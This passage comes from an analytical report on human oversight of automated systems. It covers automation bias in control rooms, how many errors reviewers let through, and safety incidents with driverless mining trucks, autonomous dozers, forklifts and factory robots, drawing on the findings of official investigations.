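If a system is right 97% of the time, people should accept about 97% of its recommendations, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove bias. The signs of excessive reliance that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists include an agreement rate well above the system's accuracy and people accepting incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. An operator who handles 50 recommendations a shift will see an error every two shifts on average if 1% are wrong, and every 20 shifts if 0.1% are wrong. With each correct recommendation in between, the operator learns that checking was unnecessary. The experiments above used an error rate of 25%, so we can't tell from them how large this effect is.

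People pay less attention to each recommendation when their workload is high. During the third formaldehyde fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none managed to. If people can't ignore irrelevant alarms when told to, they are unlikely to examine a plausible recommendation carefully at the same time.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Operators who no longer diagnose faults themselves may stop noticing when a recommendation makes no sense, even if they have time to study it. The lower awareness scores in the formaldehyde experiment are consistent with this, but they only measure what people noticed in a few minutes. Showing that operators lose skill would require following the same people for months or years.

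A careful reviewer can still miss a wrong recommendation if they rely on the same faulty data as the model. An operator who checks a recommendation against the simulated reactor's false pressure gauge will find that the two agree, and may approve it more confidently. Checking more carefully doesn't help here, because the information that would reveal the error isn't on the screen.

### Two hundred recommendations a day

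Even a good reviewer lets some errors through, and the number grows with the number of recommendations. If a site receives N recommendations a day and a share p of them is wrong, then

errors let through per day = N × p × (1 − d)

If a site receives 200 recommendations a day and 1% are wrong, there are two errors a day. A reviewer who catches 90% of them will miss about 73 a year.

| Share of errors caught | Let through per day | Let through per year |
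|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 73 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 219 |
| 39%, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 1.2 | about 445 |
| None | 2 | 730 |

Most of the 73 would probably do little harm, and an interlock might stop some of the others. But a site that counts an operator's response as a safeguard in its risk calculations should know which row of the table applies to it.

The same reviewer also rejects some correct recommendations. If they reject 2% of the 198 they see each day, that is about four, more than twice the 1.8 errors they catch. Most of their rejections would then be mistakes, and their managers might discourage them from rejecting recommendations. That would save some correct recommendations but let more errors through.

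Time also limits how many recommendations people can check. The check on the filling drum in the previous section took 4 minutes 20 seconds. At that rate, checking 200 recommendations a day would take more than 14 hours. A site with one operator per shift would have to shorten most of the checks or reduce the number of recommendations that need one.

A better model helps less than it appears to if people check its output less carefully. Suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 50% of them instead of 90%. The site then lets through 200 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.1 errors a day, or about 37 a year. The model makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the number that get through has only halved.

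A second reviewer could reduce the 73 errors a year to about seven if they also caught 90% and worked independently. But two people looking at the same screen aren't independent. If the second person catches only half of what the first one missed, about 37 errors a year remain. The second person may also check less carefully, knowing that somebody has already approved the recommendation.

### Two control-room accidents

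Official investigations of two older accidents show some of these mechanisms operating in real control rooms. The accidents are useful mainly as evidence about the people who rely on automated systems. Both involved fixed-logic automation, so they can't be used to estimate how often a language model or other learned model is wrong.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces part of the cause to alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. The software stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm without the operators knowing. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. People at neighbouring grid organizations phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because their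 own outdated information looked normal. The company's computer staff did not effectively tell the control room that the alarms had failed. Soon after 4:05 pm, the failures began to spread across the region.

The operators in Ohio took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. They had not approved a wrong recommendation, but an AI assistant that has stopped updating could mislead people in the same way. A site can guard against this by showing on screen when the assistant last processed new data and by running a regular test warning. The operators' response to the phone calls is more troubling. The calls gave them independent evidence, but they still trusted their screens, and a second source of information helps only if people are prepared to believe it over the first.

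A thunderstorm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on the morning of 24 July 1994. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries. The UK Health and Safety Executive (1997) found that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms.

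That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, which leaves no time for a check like the one on the drum. An AI recommendation that arrived in those minutes would have been one more message among hundreds. Briwa, Leva and colleagues write in *Alarm Management* that floods of alarms and wrong priorities hide important information and have repeatedly contributed to major incidents. The formaldehyde experiment supports this, since the error rate was lower with sorted alarms. It therefore makes sense for a site to fix the problems with its alarms before adding AI warnings to them.

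The false valve signal is the clearest parallel to AI. A model that received the "valve open" signal would have based its advice on that signal, and an operator who checked the advice against the same display would have seen nothing wrong. Comparing the flow into a vessel with the flow out could have revealed that liquid was building up, regardless of the valve signal.

### Remedies and their evidence

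There is only weak evidence that explanations, which designers often propose as a remedy, help people catch wrong recommendations, and a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays did not help participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 68% to 77% between the two displays in the table above, and acceptance of wrong advice rose by about as much. In *AI Knows Best?*, the tutors' advantage over lay participants was no longer significant when the AI added only a written explanation.

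*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice. Reflective questions from the AI led participants to follow correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often. Displaying the AI's confidence also helped, but a chart of its past performance left people inclined to follow the AI even when it was wrong. For the filling drum, a useful question might be "Which reading would show that the level gauge is wrong?", because the operator can't answer it by rereading the recommendation. To avoid overloading operators, a site might keep such questions for actions that are hard to reverse.

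Operators can also make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent judgements from people and AI improves accuracy. The gain depends on the two making different mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the operator in 10%, independently. Both are then wrong in only 0.1% of cases. They disagree in

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108

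or about 11% of cases. At 200 recommendations a day, that means about 22 disagreements, of which the AI causes two and the operator 20. Somebody has to resolve all of them, and an operator who always gives way to the AI gains nothing from having judged first. This method suits slow decisions such as planned power outages. It would be hard to use on the drum, where the operator has four and a half minutes in total.

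Planted test errors mainly help a site measure d, the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch. The site occasionally inserts a wrong recommendation and records whether the operator catches it, while software prevents any approved test from reaching the equipment. If operators catch 90 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 84% and 96%. Small tests can mislead, because an operator who catches ten out of ten could still have a true rate as low as 74%. Someone with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

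The medical experiment shows that researchers can plant errors in realistic, time-critical cases. None of the experiments described here tested whether planting errors regularly makes control room operators more alert. It might, since wrong recommendations would no longer be so rare. But operators may learn to recognize the tests, or dismiss a real error because they think it is a test. The planted errors should therefore resemble the model's actual mistakes, and the site should stop the tests during an upset.

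Of these remedies, only independent measurements directly address faulty data. The experiments above did not test them, so the case for them rests on engineering logic and on accidents such as Milford Haven. Even a sight glass is independent of the level gauge only if it has its own connection to the drum. The site also has to decide in advance which reading takes priority when they conflict, or operators may believe the familiar screen, as FirstEnergy's did.

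Regular manual practice might preserve the skills that a reviewer needs. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend one form of this, working through normal procedures when time allows, but their advice rests on the awareness scores and their uneven questions. Practising on a simulator avoids the risk that training will make the real plant run less well. A site could have each operator handle a few faults every three months with the assistant switched off, and compare their recovery times with those from before the assistant was introduced. If the times get steadily longer, the operators are losing the skill they need to take over from the AI, and probably some of their ability to tell when it is wrong.

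## Clearing routes and areas for driverless mining machines

A driverless haul truck works in closed-loop mode. The mine's control system assigns a route, and the truck follows it by satellite positioning. The truck brakes when it detects an obstacle and drives on when the way is clear.

Driverless trucks move too often for anyone to approve each movement. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) quotes a controller who says one person looks after 25 trucks on average, with one "builder" to set up the work. If each truck needed approval twice a minute for a turn, stop or start, that controller would receive 50 requests a minute.

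People therefore approve the conditions in which the trucks move: the map, the route, entry to the autonomous area and changes of operating mode. One approval may cover thousands of movements, so a mistake affects every truck that uses the road until someone corrects it.

### Releases and their field checks

The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) covers these approvals but leaves the procedures to each mine. Mine operators and equipment makers helped to write it. The field checks below are based on an interpretation of the risks the code lists.

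| Release | What it allows | Check in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The system treats an area as ground that machines can use | Compare the survey with the edges, banks and stockpiles as they are now |
| Route | Trucks use a road, junction or turning loop | Drive the route, and confirm that the junction has signs and other drivers know about it |
| Entry | A person or crewed vehicle goes into the autonomous area | Confirm that the vehicle appears in the system and that any lock on the area is active |
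| Change of mode | A machine switches between autonomous and manual operation | Read the mode light on the machine, and get the controller's confirmation |
| Restart | Stopped machines move again | Account for everyone who has left a cab or approached a machine |

The map needs checking often because digging changes the mine's shape. Under the code, mine designers should verify survey data, and outdated survey plans are listed as a possible source of error. In May 2018, somebody at a Western Australian mine made an error when updating the boundary for an autonomous drill rig. The rig drove past a line of cones into an area where a crewed drill was working. Workers saw it and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from the other drill. The type of system controlling the rig is unknown. Somebody walking the new boundary would probably have seen that it crossed the cones.

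At one mine, drivers of light vehicles had to lock a work area electronically to keep driverless trucks out. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite research there which found that trucks drove into areas where a driver had forgotten to set the lock or had not set it properly. Drivers should therefore check that the area is displayed as locked before going in. Where a mine can't keep large and small vehicles apart, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) has a stricter rule that all mobile machines must stop before support vehicles or pedestrians enter.

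The 2015 code mentions procedures for "checking, clearing and acknowledging the transition" when a machine changes mode. This presumably means that somebody checks the machine's state, makes sure that people are clear of it, and gets a reply from the controller before the change. People can also change the mode by accident. In June 2014, a worker calibrating a truck from the cab switched it to manual, and fifteen seconds later the truck drove up a windrow, a ridge of loose earth that serves as a barrier. The system type is unknown.

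### Report 226: a junction that existed only on the screen

A collision on 16 August 2014 shows what can happen when a mine releases a route without the field check. According to WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* (Significant Incident Report No. 226), a control room operator on night shift at an open pit directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to a position beneath an excavator's bucket. A water cart, which sprays roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way with a driver on board.

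The control system contained both the intersection and the loop, but there were no signs or markings on the ground, and nobody had told the drivers what the intersection was for. The truck turned across the water cart's path at about 40 km/h. The water cart's driver tried to avoid it, but the vehicles collided. The truck was badly damaged and the driver had minor injuries. The report doesn't identify the type of system, so it is unknown whether it used a learned model, although following an assigned path and braking for an obstacle would not require one.

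The loop became available in the control system before anyone confirmed that the intersection was marked and that drivers knew about it. WorkSafe WA also blames inadequate management of changes to roads in that system. A mine could prevent a repeat by keeping a new loop locked until someone at the intersection confirms that the signs are up.

The water cart had a screen showing the truck's intended path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe similar trouble with these screens in other incidents. One driver misread a truck's position on the map while a light tower shone into the windscreen. Another couldn't find the truck's path and was zooming out when its headlights turned towards him. A third was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats. The screen is useful for planning a trip, but it's a poor substitute for a sign at an intersection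 because looking at it takes the driver's attention off the road.

### Why a late check may fail

WorkSafe WA found that the truck's speed and response time left it unable to prevent the collision. A vehicle's stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the time before the brakes act, and a the rate at which it then slows. At 40 km/h, v is 11.1 metres per second. The report gives neither t nor a, so the values here are illustrative: a response of 1 second, with braking at 2 m/s² on a firm road and 1 m/s² on a slippery one. On the firm road, the truck covers 11 metres before it brakes and 31 while braking, 42 in total. On the slippery road it needs 73.

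| Speed | Response time | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1 second | 2 m/s² | 42 m |
| 40 km/h | 1 second | 1 m/s² | 73 m |
| 40 km/h | 5 seconds | 2 m/s² | 86 m |
| 40 km/h | 5 seconds | 1 m/s² | 117 m |
| 20 km/h | 1 second | 1 m/s² | 21 m |

If the truck's sensors detect a stationary water cart 50 metres ahead, the truck stops with 8 metres to spare on the firm road. On the slippery road, it hits the cart at about 24 km/h, even though the sensors work and the brakes come on within a second. If the cart is also approaching at 40 km/h and needs the same distance to stop, the two vehicles have to detect each other when they are at least 84 metres apart on the firm road and 146 metres apart on the slippery road.

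A controller does worse than the sensors in such a case. In the rows with a 5-second response, the controller has five seconds to notice an alarm, find the right truck among 25 and press stop. The truck travels 56 metres in that time, so it has passed the water cart's position before it begins to brake.

Downhill slopes make stopping harder. On a 7-degree slope, gravity reduces a truck's braking rate by about 1.2 m/s², so a truck that manages 2 m/s² on level ground is left with 0.8 and would need about 88 metres to stop from 40 km/h. In July 2017, an empty driverless truck was going down a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It slid to one side and came to rest against a windrow nine seconds later. The initial investigation indicated that somebody had put too much water on the ramp, and an engineering analysis found that the truck had operated as designed (system type: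 unknown).

The useful check is of the road, before the truck arrives. Controllers can't see the road surface, so they rely on people in the pit to report its condition. If someone reports a wet ramp, controllers can lower the speed limit for the whole fleet, and the last row of the table shows how much that helps. To help prevent the problem, the 2026 code also advises water cart drivers to spray in patches and avoid soaking junctions, slopes and places where vehicles brake.

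### Report 286: trucks that were only waiting

On 29 December 2019, two workers walked up to a pair of stationary trucks that were about to drive off. DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), a report by the state's mines department of the time and numbered 286, gives this sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped.
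2. Staff believed that all vehicles in the area had lost communication and that the trucks could not resume by themselves. Two operators went out to drive them away by hand.
3. In fact, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the system was holding a "safety bubble" around those vehicles.
4. Following instructions, staff deactivated the disconnected vehicles. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared.
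5. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board.

One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past. DMIRS doesn't identify the type of system, so the label is again unknown.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which a truck stops because of some condition and may continue once the condition ends. They should have been suspended to be safe to approach. A truck is stationary in either state, but each truck had lights that indicated its mode. The operators didn't observe the lights. The missed verification was confirming, by the lights and with the control room, that both trucks were suspended before anyone approached.

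A second check was missing, although DMIRS doesn't put it this way. Deactivating the last vehicle was in effect a command to restart the trucks, but nobody seems to have realized this. If the staff had treated it as a restart, they would have had a reason to ask where the two operators were. DMIRS does list the ability to override critical safety controls as a contributory cause, and it wants mines to assess the risk before allowing such overrides.

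The horns gave the operators some warning. For ordinary mining vehicles, the 2026 code recommends two beeps, then a five-second delay before driving forward. Five seconds is enough to step aside, but probably not enough to climb down a haul truck's ladder. DMIRS also notes that earlier communication problems may have made staff less wary. A long run of good advice can encourage automation bias in a similar way.

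### Goonyella: the connection returns

A similar restart caused a collision in Queensland in August 2023. After a loss of communication, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back, and a driverless truck that had been waiting to be loaded began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator couldn't move the boom in time. The truck damaged one of the excavator's hydraulic cylinders but injured nobody, according to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023). *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, published by Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine as BHP Mitsubishi Alliance's Goonyella. The type of system is unknown.

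The chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. A working connection was therefore enough to restart the truck, even though it did not show that the area was clear. The inspectorate asked mines whether they require confirmation from the operators on a circuit before restarting the circuit, and whether an excavator should detect when its seat is empty. A mining union representative said that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area.

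Requiring confirmation would put the restart in supervised mode, even though the driving that follows is closed-loop. If 25 trucks wait three minutes for everyone to answer, the mine loses 75 truck-minutes per outage. That loss is small if the network fails once a month. If it fails several times a shift, managers will want to shorten the procedure, but they would do better to repair the network.

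### The Wilpinjong dozer

At Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, three separate checks failed before a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into an excavator on 27 May 2019. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), each dozer worked its own strip of ground, called a slot. An operator in a control trailer made the first push by remote control, and the dozer then repeated the job alone. It could make up to 12 passes without intervention before it stopped and waited for the operator to reconnect. The dozer reversed to programmed coordinates and stopped if its tracks slipped, which suggests fixed-logic automation, though the regulator doesn't name the type.

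The first check to fail was the windrow that procedures required between the dozer slots and the excavator. The excavator's operator saw one behind slot 16 at the start of the shift, but it was missing when the machines collided. Two officials had inspected the area at about 10:30 that morning, and the mine's inspections did not identify the gap. The dozers moved so often that day that the windrow was an unreliable barrier, and a morning inspection was weak evidence of its condition after lunch.

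Electronic tracking should have made up for the missing barrier. But the excavator had never been fitted with the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled the tracking system it did have, so neither the dozers nor their operator could locate the excavator.

The workers had to rely on conversation instead. After lunch, the excavator operator told the trainee running the dozers and the trainee's instructor where he planned to work, but they didn't discuss where each dozer was. The excavator operator believed that all three had moved to the southern end, but one was still working in slot 16.

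At about 1:40 pm, the excavator moved past the end of the windrow and into that slot. The dozer backed into it, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving toward its coordinates. It stopped 14 seconds after the first contact, once its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The dozer operator was busy with a fault on another machine. The excavator operator was unhurt but couldn't get through at first because the radio channel was in use.

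The mine had considered collision avoidance equipment for crewed machines before the accident but judged it not reasonably practicable. Afterwards it installed a system that warns when a dozer is within 25 metres of the excavator's centre and stops the dozer at 20 metres. Anyone who enters the area must also carry a device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres. These controls replaced the windrows. They could fail because of a broken sensor, as the earlier tracking system did, so it is important that the mine also added them to the equipment that staff test before operations start.

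The regulator says that people often assume existing controls are adequate if they know of no earlier incident. At Wilpinjong, the number of these dozers grew from one in 2015 to four in 2018, and the risk assessment did not address whether the extra movements called for more protection.

### Fifty-three incident summaries

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, most of them at the University of Queensland, looked for patterns in 53 summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks that the Western Australian regulator had published. The incidents happened between January 2010 and May 2021, and some had little to do with automation, such as a lightning strike that made a tyre explode.

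In the most common type of incident, which occurred eighteen times, a crewed vehicle entered the path that the system had reserved for a driverless truck, and the truck braked. Seven of these encroachments ended in a collision. Ten incidents involved a loss of traction on wet roads. The review also includes the collision in Report 226 and the near miss in Report 286, both described above, so those two cases are not additional evidence.

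Fewer than 7 in 18 encroachments probably lead to a collision, because a near miss may go unreported, while a collision leaves damage that somebody has to explain. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a driverless truck that had braked for it. The driver neither stopped nor reported it, and the mine found out from its replays. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, but it might not have been able to on a wet road.

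The summaries also don't include how many hours the trucks worked or how often crewed vehicles crossed their paths, so they can't provide an accident rate. They are better evidence of where checks are weak, which appears to be where people and driverless machines share a road.

Many of these checks go through the control room, which is often overloaded. A researcher cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues saw controllers work up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break. Routine requests to enter the site interrupt people building roads in the system, a task that needs long concentration. A mine that wants careful releases could start by having different people handle entry requests and build roads.

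### The fall in incidents at Jimblebar

Driverless trucks may still be much safer overall. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years when BHP was introducing driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this figure from a 2022 analysis by Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, and report that safety at the site continued to improve afterwards.

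The comparison follows one mine, so differences in geology or climate between sites can't explain the fall. It also counts incidents with both manual and driverless trucks, so the total would not have fallen if automation had only moved incidents from one group to the other.

It doesn't control for other changes in those four years. A mine that introduces driverless trucks usually also restricts access, redesigns roads, retrains staff and fits tracking screens to its other vehicles. Some of these measures might have reduced incidents with human drivers too. Reporting may also have changed. The published summary doesn't divide the fall by severity, so a large drop in minor scrapes could hide a much smaller drop in potentially fatal collisions. There was also no similar mine without automation to compare with over the same years.

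Rio Tinto reports about a tenfold difference in near-miss collisions between its autonomous and manual sites. Comparing sites avoids the problem of changes over time, but the sites may differ in layout, traffic and age. The two comparisons have different weaknesses and agree on the direction, so it is more likely that a good part of the improvement is real.

Driverless trucks also can't have accidents caused by a driver's microsleep. In the first eight months of 2023, the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate received 25 reports of collisions or unplanned movements of heavy vehicles that mentioned a microsleep, and 80% of the workers involved were driving rear dump trucks.

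Total incidents can fall sharply even when releases have serious gaps. In an invented example, a mine has 100 incidents a year, 95 from driving errors and 5 from faulty releases of maps, routes or restarts. Automation removes 93 of the driving incidents but adds one from a faulty release. The total falls by 92% to 8, and 6 of those 8 come from faulty releases. A mine therefore can't use a figure like Jimblebar's to justify skipping a field check.

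These figures are also getting old. About 1,070 driverless haul trucks were operating worldwide in 2022, and a forecast that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite put the number above 1,800 by the end of 2025. Newer accidents can be hard to classify at first. On 24 July 2026, a worker died when a light vehicle and a haul truck collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The summary in Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) doesn't state whether the truck had a driver, so the accident can't yet count for or against automation.

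### Current codes of practice

Western Australia's 2015 code is still the state's most detailed guidance on these checks. It lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" as a risk, which is what had happened the year before in the incident described in Report 226. It also warns against restarting a vehicle remotely without appropriate awareness of its surroundings. The near miss in Report 286 happened four years later, so at least that hazard was already known.

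The code does not apply to remote operations centres, although mining companies are increasingly moving their controllers there. It also refers to a 1994 mining law that the state has since replaced. The state's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that a review would align the code with the newer law and reflect changes in technology. In February 2025, the 2015 code was still available on WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* page.

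The 2026 traffic code falls under the newer law and has its own section on autonomous machines. Companies must show the regulator that their safety management can accommodate the machines before introducing them. The code also states that many mining incidents have followed a change in traffic arrangements, and it requires a process for managing such changes.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that existing standards and guidelines, including the 2015 code, pay too little attention to how people and the technology work together. They recommend that mines buying equipment require suppliers to submit a plan for how people will work with it, covering staffing, training and screen design. That could help with the mode lights in Report 286, since a buyer can ask for a signal that a worker will notice from the ground before reaching the ladder.

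The 2026 code's examples of machines that mines can automate include water carts, which were not on the 2015 list. If the water cart in the 2014 collision had been driverless, nobody would have been on board to be injured, but someone would still have to approach a driverless cart on foot when it broke down.

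## Isolating, testing and restarting factory robots

Factories can keep people away from robots more easily than mines can keep them away from trucks, because most factory robots stand on a fixed base and a fence can surround everything the arm can reach. The danger comes when someone goes inside the fence, for instance to free a jammed part.

### From risk assessment to restart

The first check is a written risk assessment. The integrator (the company that builds the robot into a working installation) must make sure that one exists before commissioning, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's technical manual. A team lists the tasks, the hazards of each task and a measure against each hazard. Even identical robots need separate assessments, because one may stand next to a wall where somebody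 could be trapped. A list that covers only normal production leaves out the jobs most likely to bring a person inside the fence.

An engineer then tests the motion program in manual mode, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second. The engineer may stand inside the fence, holding a control with a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops whether a startled person lets go or clenches their hand. At that speed, an arm half a metre away takes two seconds to reach the engineer. At 2 metres a second, it takes a quarter of a second and has 64 times the kinetic energy. The slow test shows the path but not whether the gripper can hold a heavy part at full speed, so somebody has to test that from outside the fence.

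Before the robot runs automatically, someone confirms that the guarded space is empty. An interlock normally stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate shouldn't restart it, because another person may still be inside. The restart button therefore belongs outside the fence, and whoever presses it needs to see the whole space or account for everyone who went in. OSHA accepts automatic restart in some installations where people and robots share a space, provided that sensors confirm everyone has left. The check then depends on how reliable the sensors are.

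Maintenance calls for lockout, which means isolating a machine from its energy and physically preventing anyone from reconnecting it. A typical procedure runs like this:

1. Stop the robot and switch off its supply at the main disconnect.
2. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the disconnect and keeps the key.
3. Release stored energy, such as compressed air, and support any raised arm that could fall.
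4. Press the start button to confirm that nothing moves.
5. After the job, account for people and tools. Each worker removes their own lock, and one of them restarts the robot from outside.

Pressing stop is no substitute for isolating the robot. In what OSHA calls a monitored standstill, the motors keep their power so that the robot can resume quickly. Some jobs, such as tracing an intermittent fault, need power. For these jobs, the robot should stay in manual mode, with the person inside the cell holding the three-position switch.

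### Checking the program and checking the space

A program test shows where the arm will go, and its result stays valid until somebody changes the program, the parts or the surroundings, which may not happen for months. Checking the space shows whether anyone is in the way, but the result can be out of date a second later. If a robot jams six times a day, 250 days a year, its operators have to check the space 1,500 times a year but may need to test the program only two or three times.

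A robot can injure a person in its path even when its program is correct. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent a signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker (system type: unknown). The program apparently did what its programmer intended, so simulation or formal verification of the program alone would probably not have revealed a problem, but lockout would have prevented the accident.

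Workers can't reliably learn a robot's program by watching it run. OSHA notes that programs often include rare movements, and that one program can call another that runs at a different speed. A mechanic who has watched a hundred identical cycles may step into the path of a movement that occurs only after a fault.

### Forty-one deaths and 77 severe accidents

The best US evidence on deaths is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in those 26 years.

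| What the description of the death included | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary robot | 34 | 83% |
| A robot that struck the worker while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Maintenance on the robot at the time | 24 | 59% |
| A robot cell, cage or light curtain | 10 | 24% |

Seventeen of the 24 maintenance cases specify the work, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Workers often expect to finish these jobs in a minute or two. Lockout can take longer than the job, which makes it tempting to skip. OSHA lists pressure to resume production among the sources of robot hazards.

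The shares for maintenance and cages are minimum figures, because a short description may leave these details out. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from the first 13 years and 73% of those from the last 13. The later descriptions were also fuller in other ways, so the increase may be due to better records.

Non-fatal accidents differ somewhat from fatal ones. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) reviewed the reports that US employers send to OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 involving mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can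 detect a single hand or foot. A system that detects only whole bodies could miss fingers in the gripper.

Both studies are consistent with *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), which sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns. More than 60% of the reports involved "unexpected activation". Sensor and signal errors were more frequent in the later reports, which matters for installations that use sensors to determine when to restart.

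### What the counts leave out

Layne searched for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each case. Layne believes the study undercounts deaths, and says that searching for "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more cases. For example, the original search could miss a description that says "the manipulator pinned him against the press".

Keyword searches also pick up cases that have little to do with robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "Robot" include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer list of keywords, including misspellings such as "robto". That search found 2,399 possible claims, and reviewers accepted 1,076 of them as related to robots. Reviewers can remove false matches by reading the results, but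 they can't recover cases the search missed.

Even the accepted claims cover more than robots hitting people. About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In a third of the claims, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot had power.

Like the summaries of haul-truck incidents, the fatality and severe-injury studies don't give an accident rate because they don't measure exposure, such as the number of robots, the hours people work near them or the number of times someone enters a guarded space. Suppose two factories each have two accidents a year, but workers enter the robots' guarded spaces 1,000 times a year in one and 20,000 times in the other. The accident rate is 1 in 500 entries in the first factory and 1 in 10,000 in the second. For the same reason, the 54 accidents with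 stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones don't show that stationary robots are more dangerous, since factories may have more of them.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, but these data are not enough to calculate by how much. Ohio's claims fell by 51% over 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate rates because they had no reliable employee counts.

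### A forklift that restarted itself

In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old warehouse coordinator at a water bottling company in Washington State. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, summarizes the state's investigation. The forklift navigated using lasers and reflectors, and it stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstruction. A fixed-logic rule restarted it automatically once the obstruction was gone.

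The coordinator heard the alarm. Investigators believe he then tried to pull a piece of stuck plastic off the forks while bending or kneeling under them, where the sensors could not detect him. When the plastic came free, the forklift resumed work and its raised forks came down on him.

Investigators believe the worker had not isolated the forklift by setting its emergency stop, which the manufacturer says is required before removing an obstruction. A clear sensor was enough for the forklift to move, much as a restored connection was enough for the driverless truck at Goonyella.

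The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks, all of which depend on a worker remembering to use the emergency stop while an alarm is sounding. A stronger remedy would be a forklift that stays stopped after every obstruction until somebody presses a reset button out of reach of the forks. This would cause some delay whenever a scrap of plastic blew past a sensor.

*재해사례연구 기계분야*, a Korean accident case study, describes a worker killed in April 2002 by a robot that moved parts between two presses. The robot had stopped, and the worker stepped between the presses to test a sensor. The robot then suddenly moved and struck the worker's head. The type of system is unknown. Nobody had cut the main power, and the case study recommends lockout, a fence and an interlocked gate.

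In June 2025, a temporary worker on a Japanese welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment and became trapped. The worker died in January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況* (2026). The short entry doesn't identify the type of system or describe any isolation of the equipment.

### The man and the box in Goseong

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man who had come to check whether it was working properly. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking. On that account, an error in AI image recognition appears to have caused the death.

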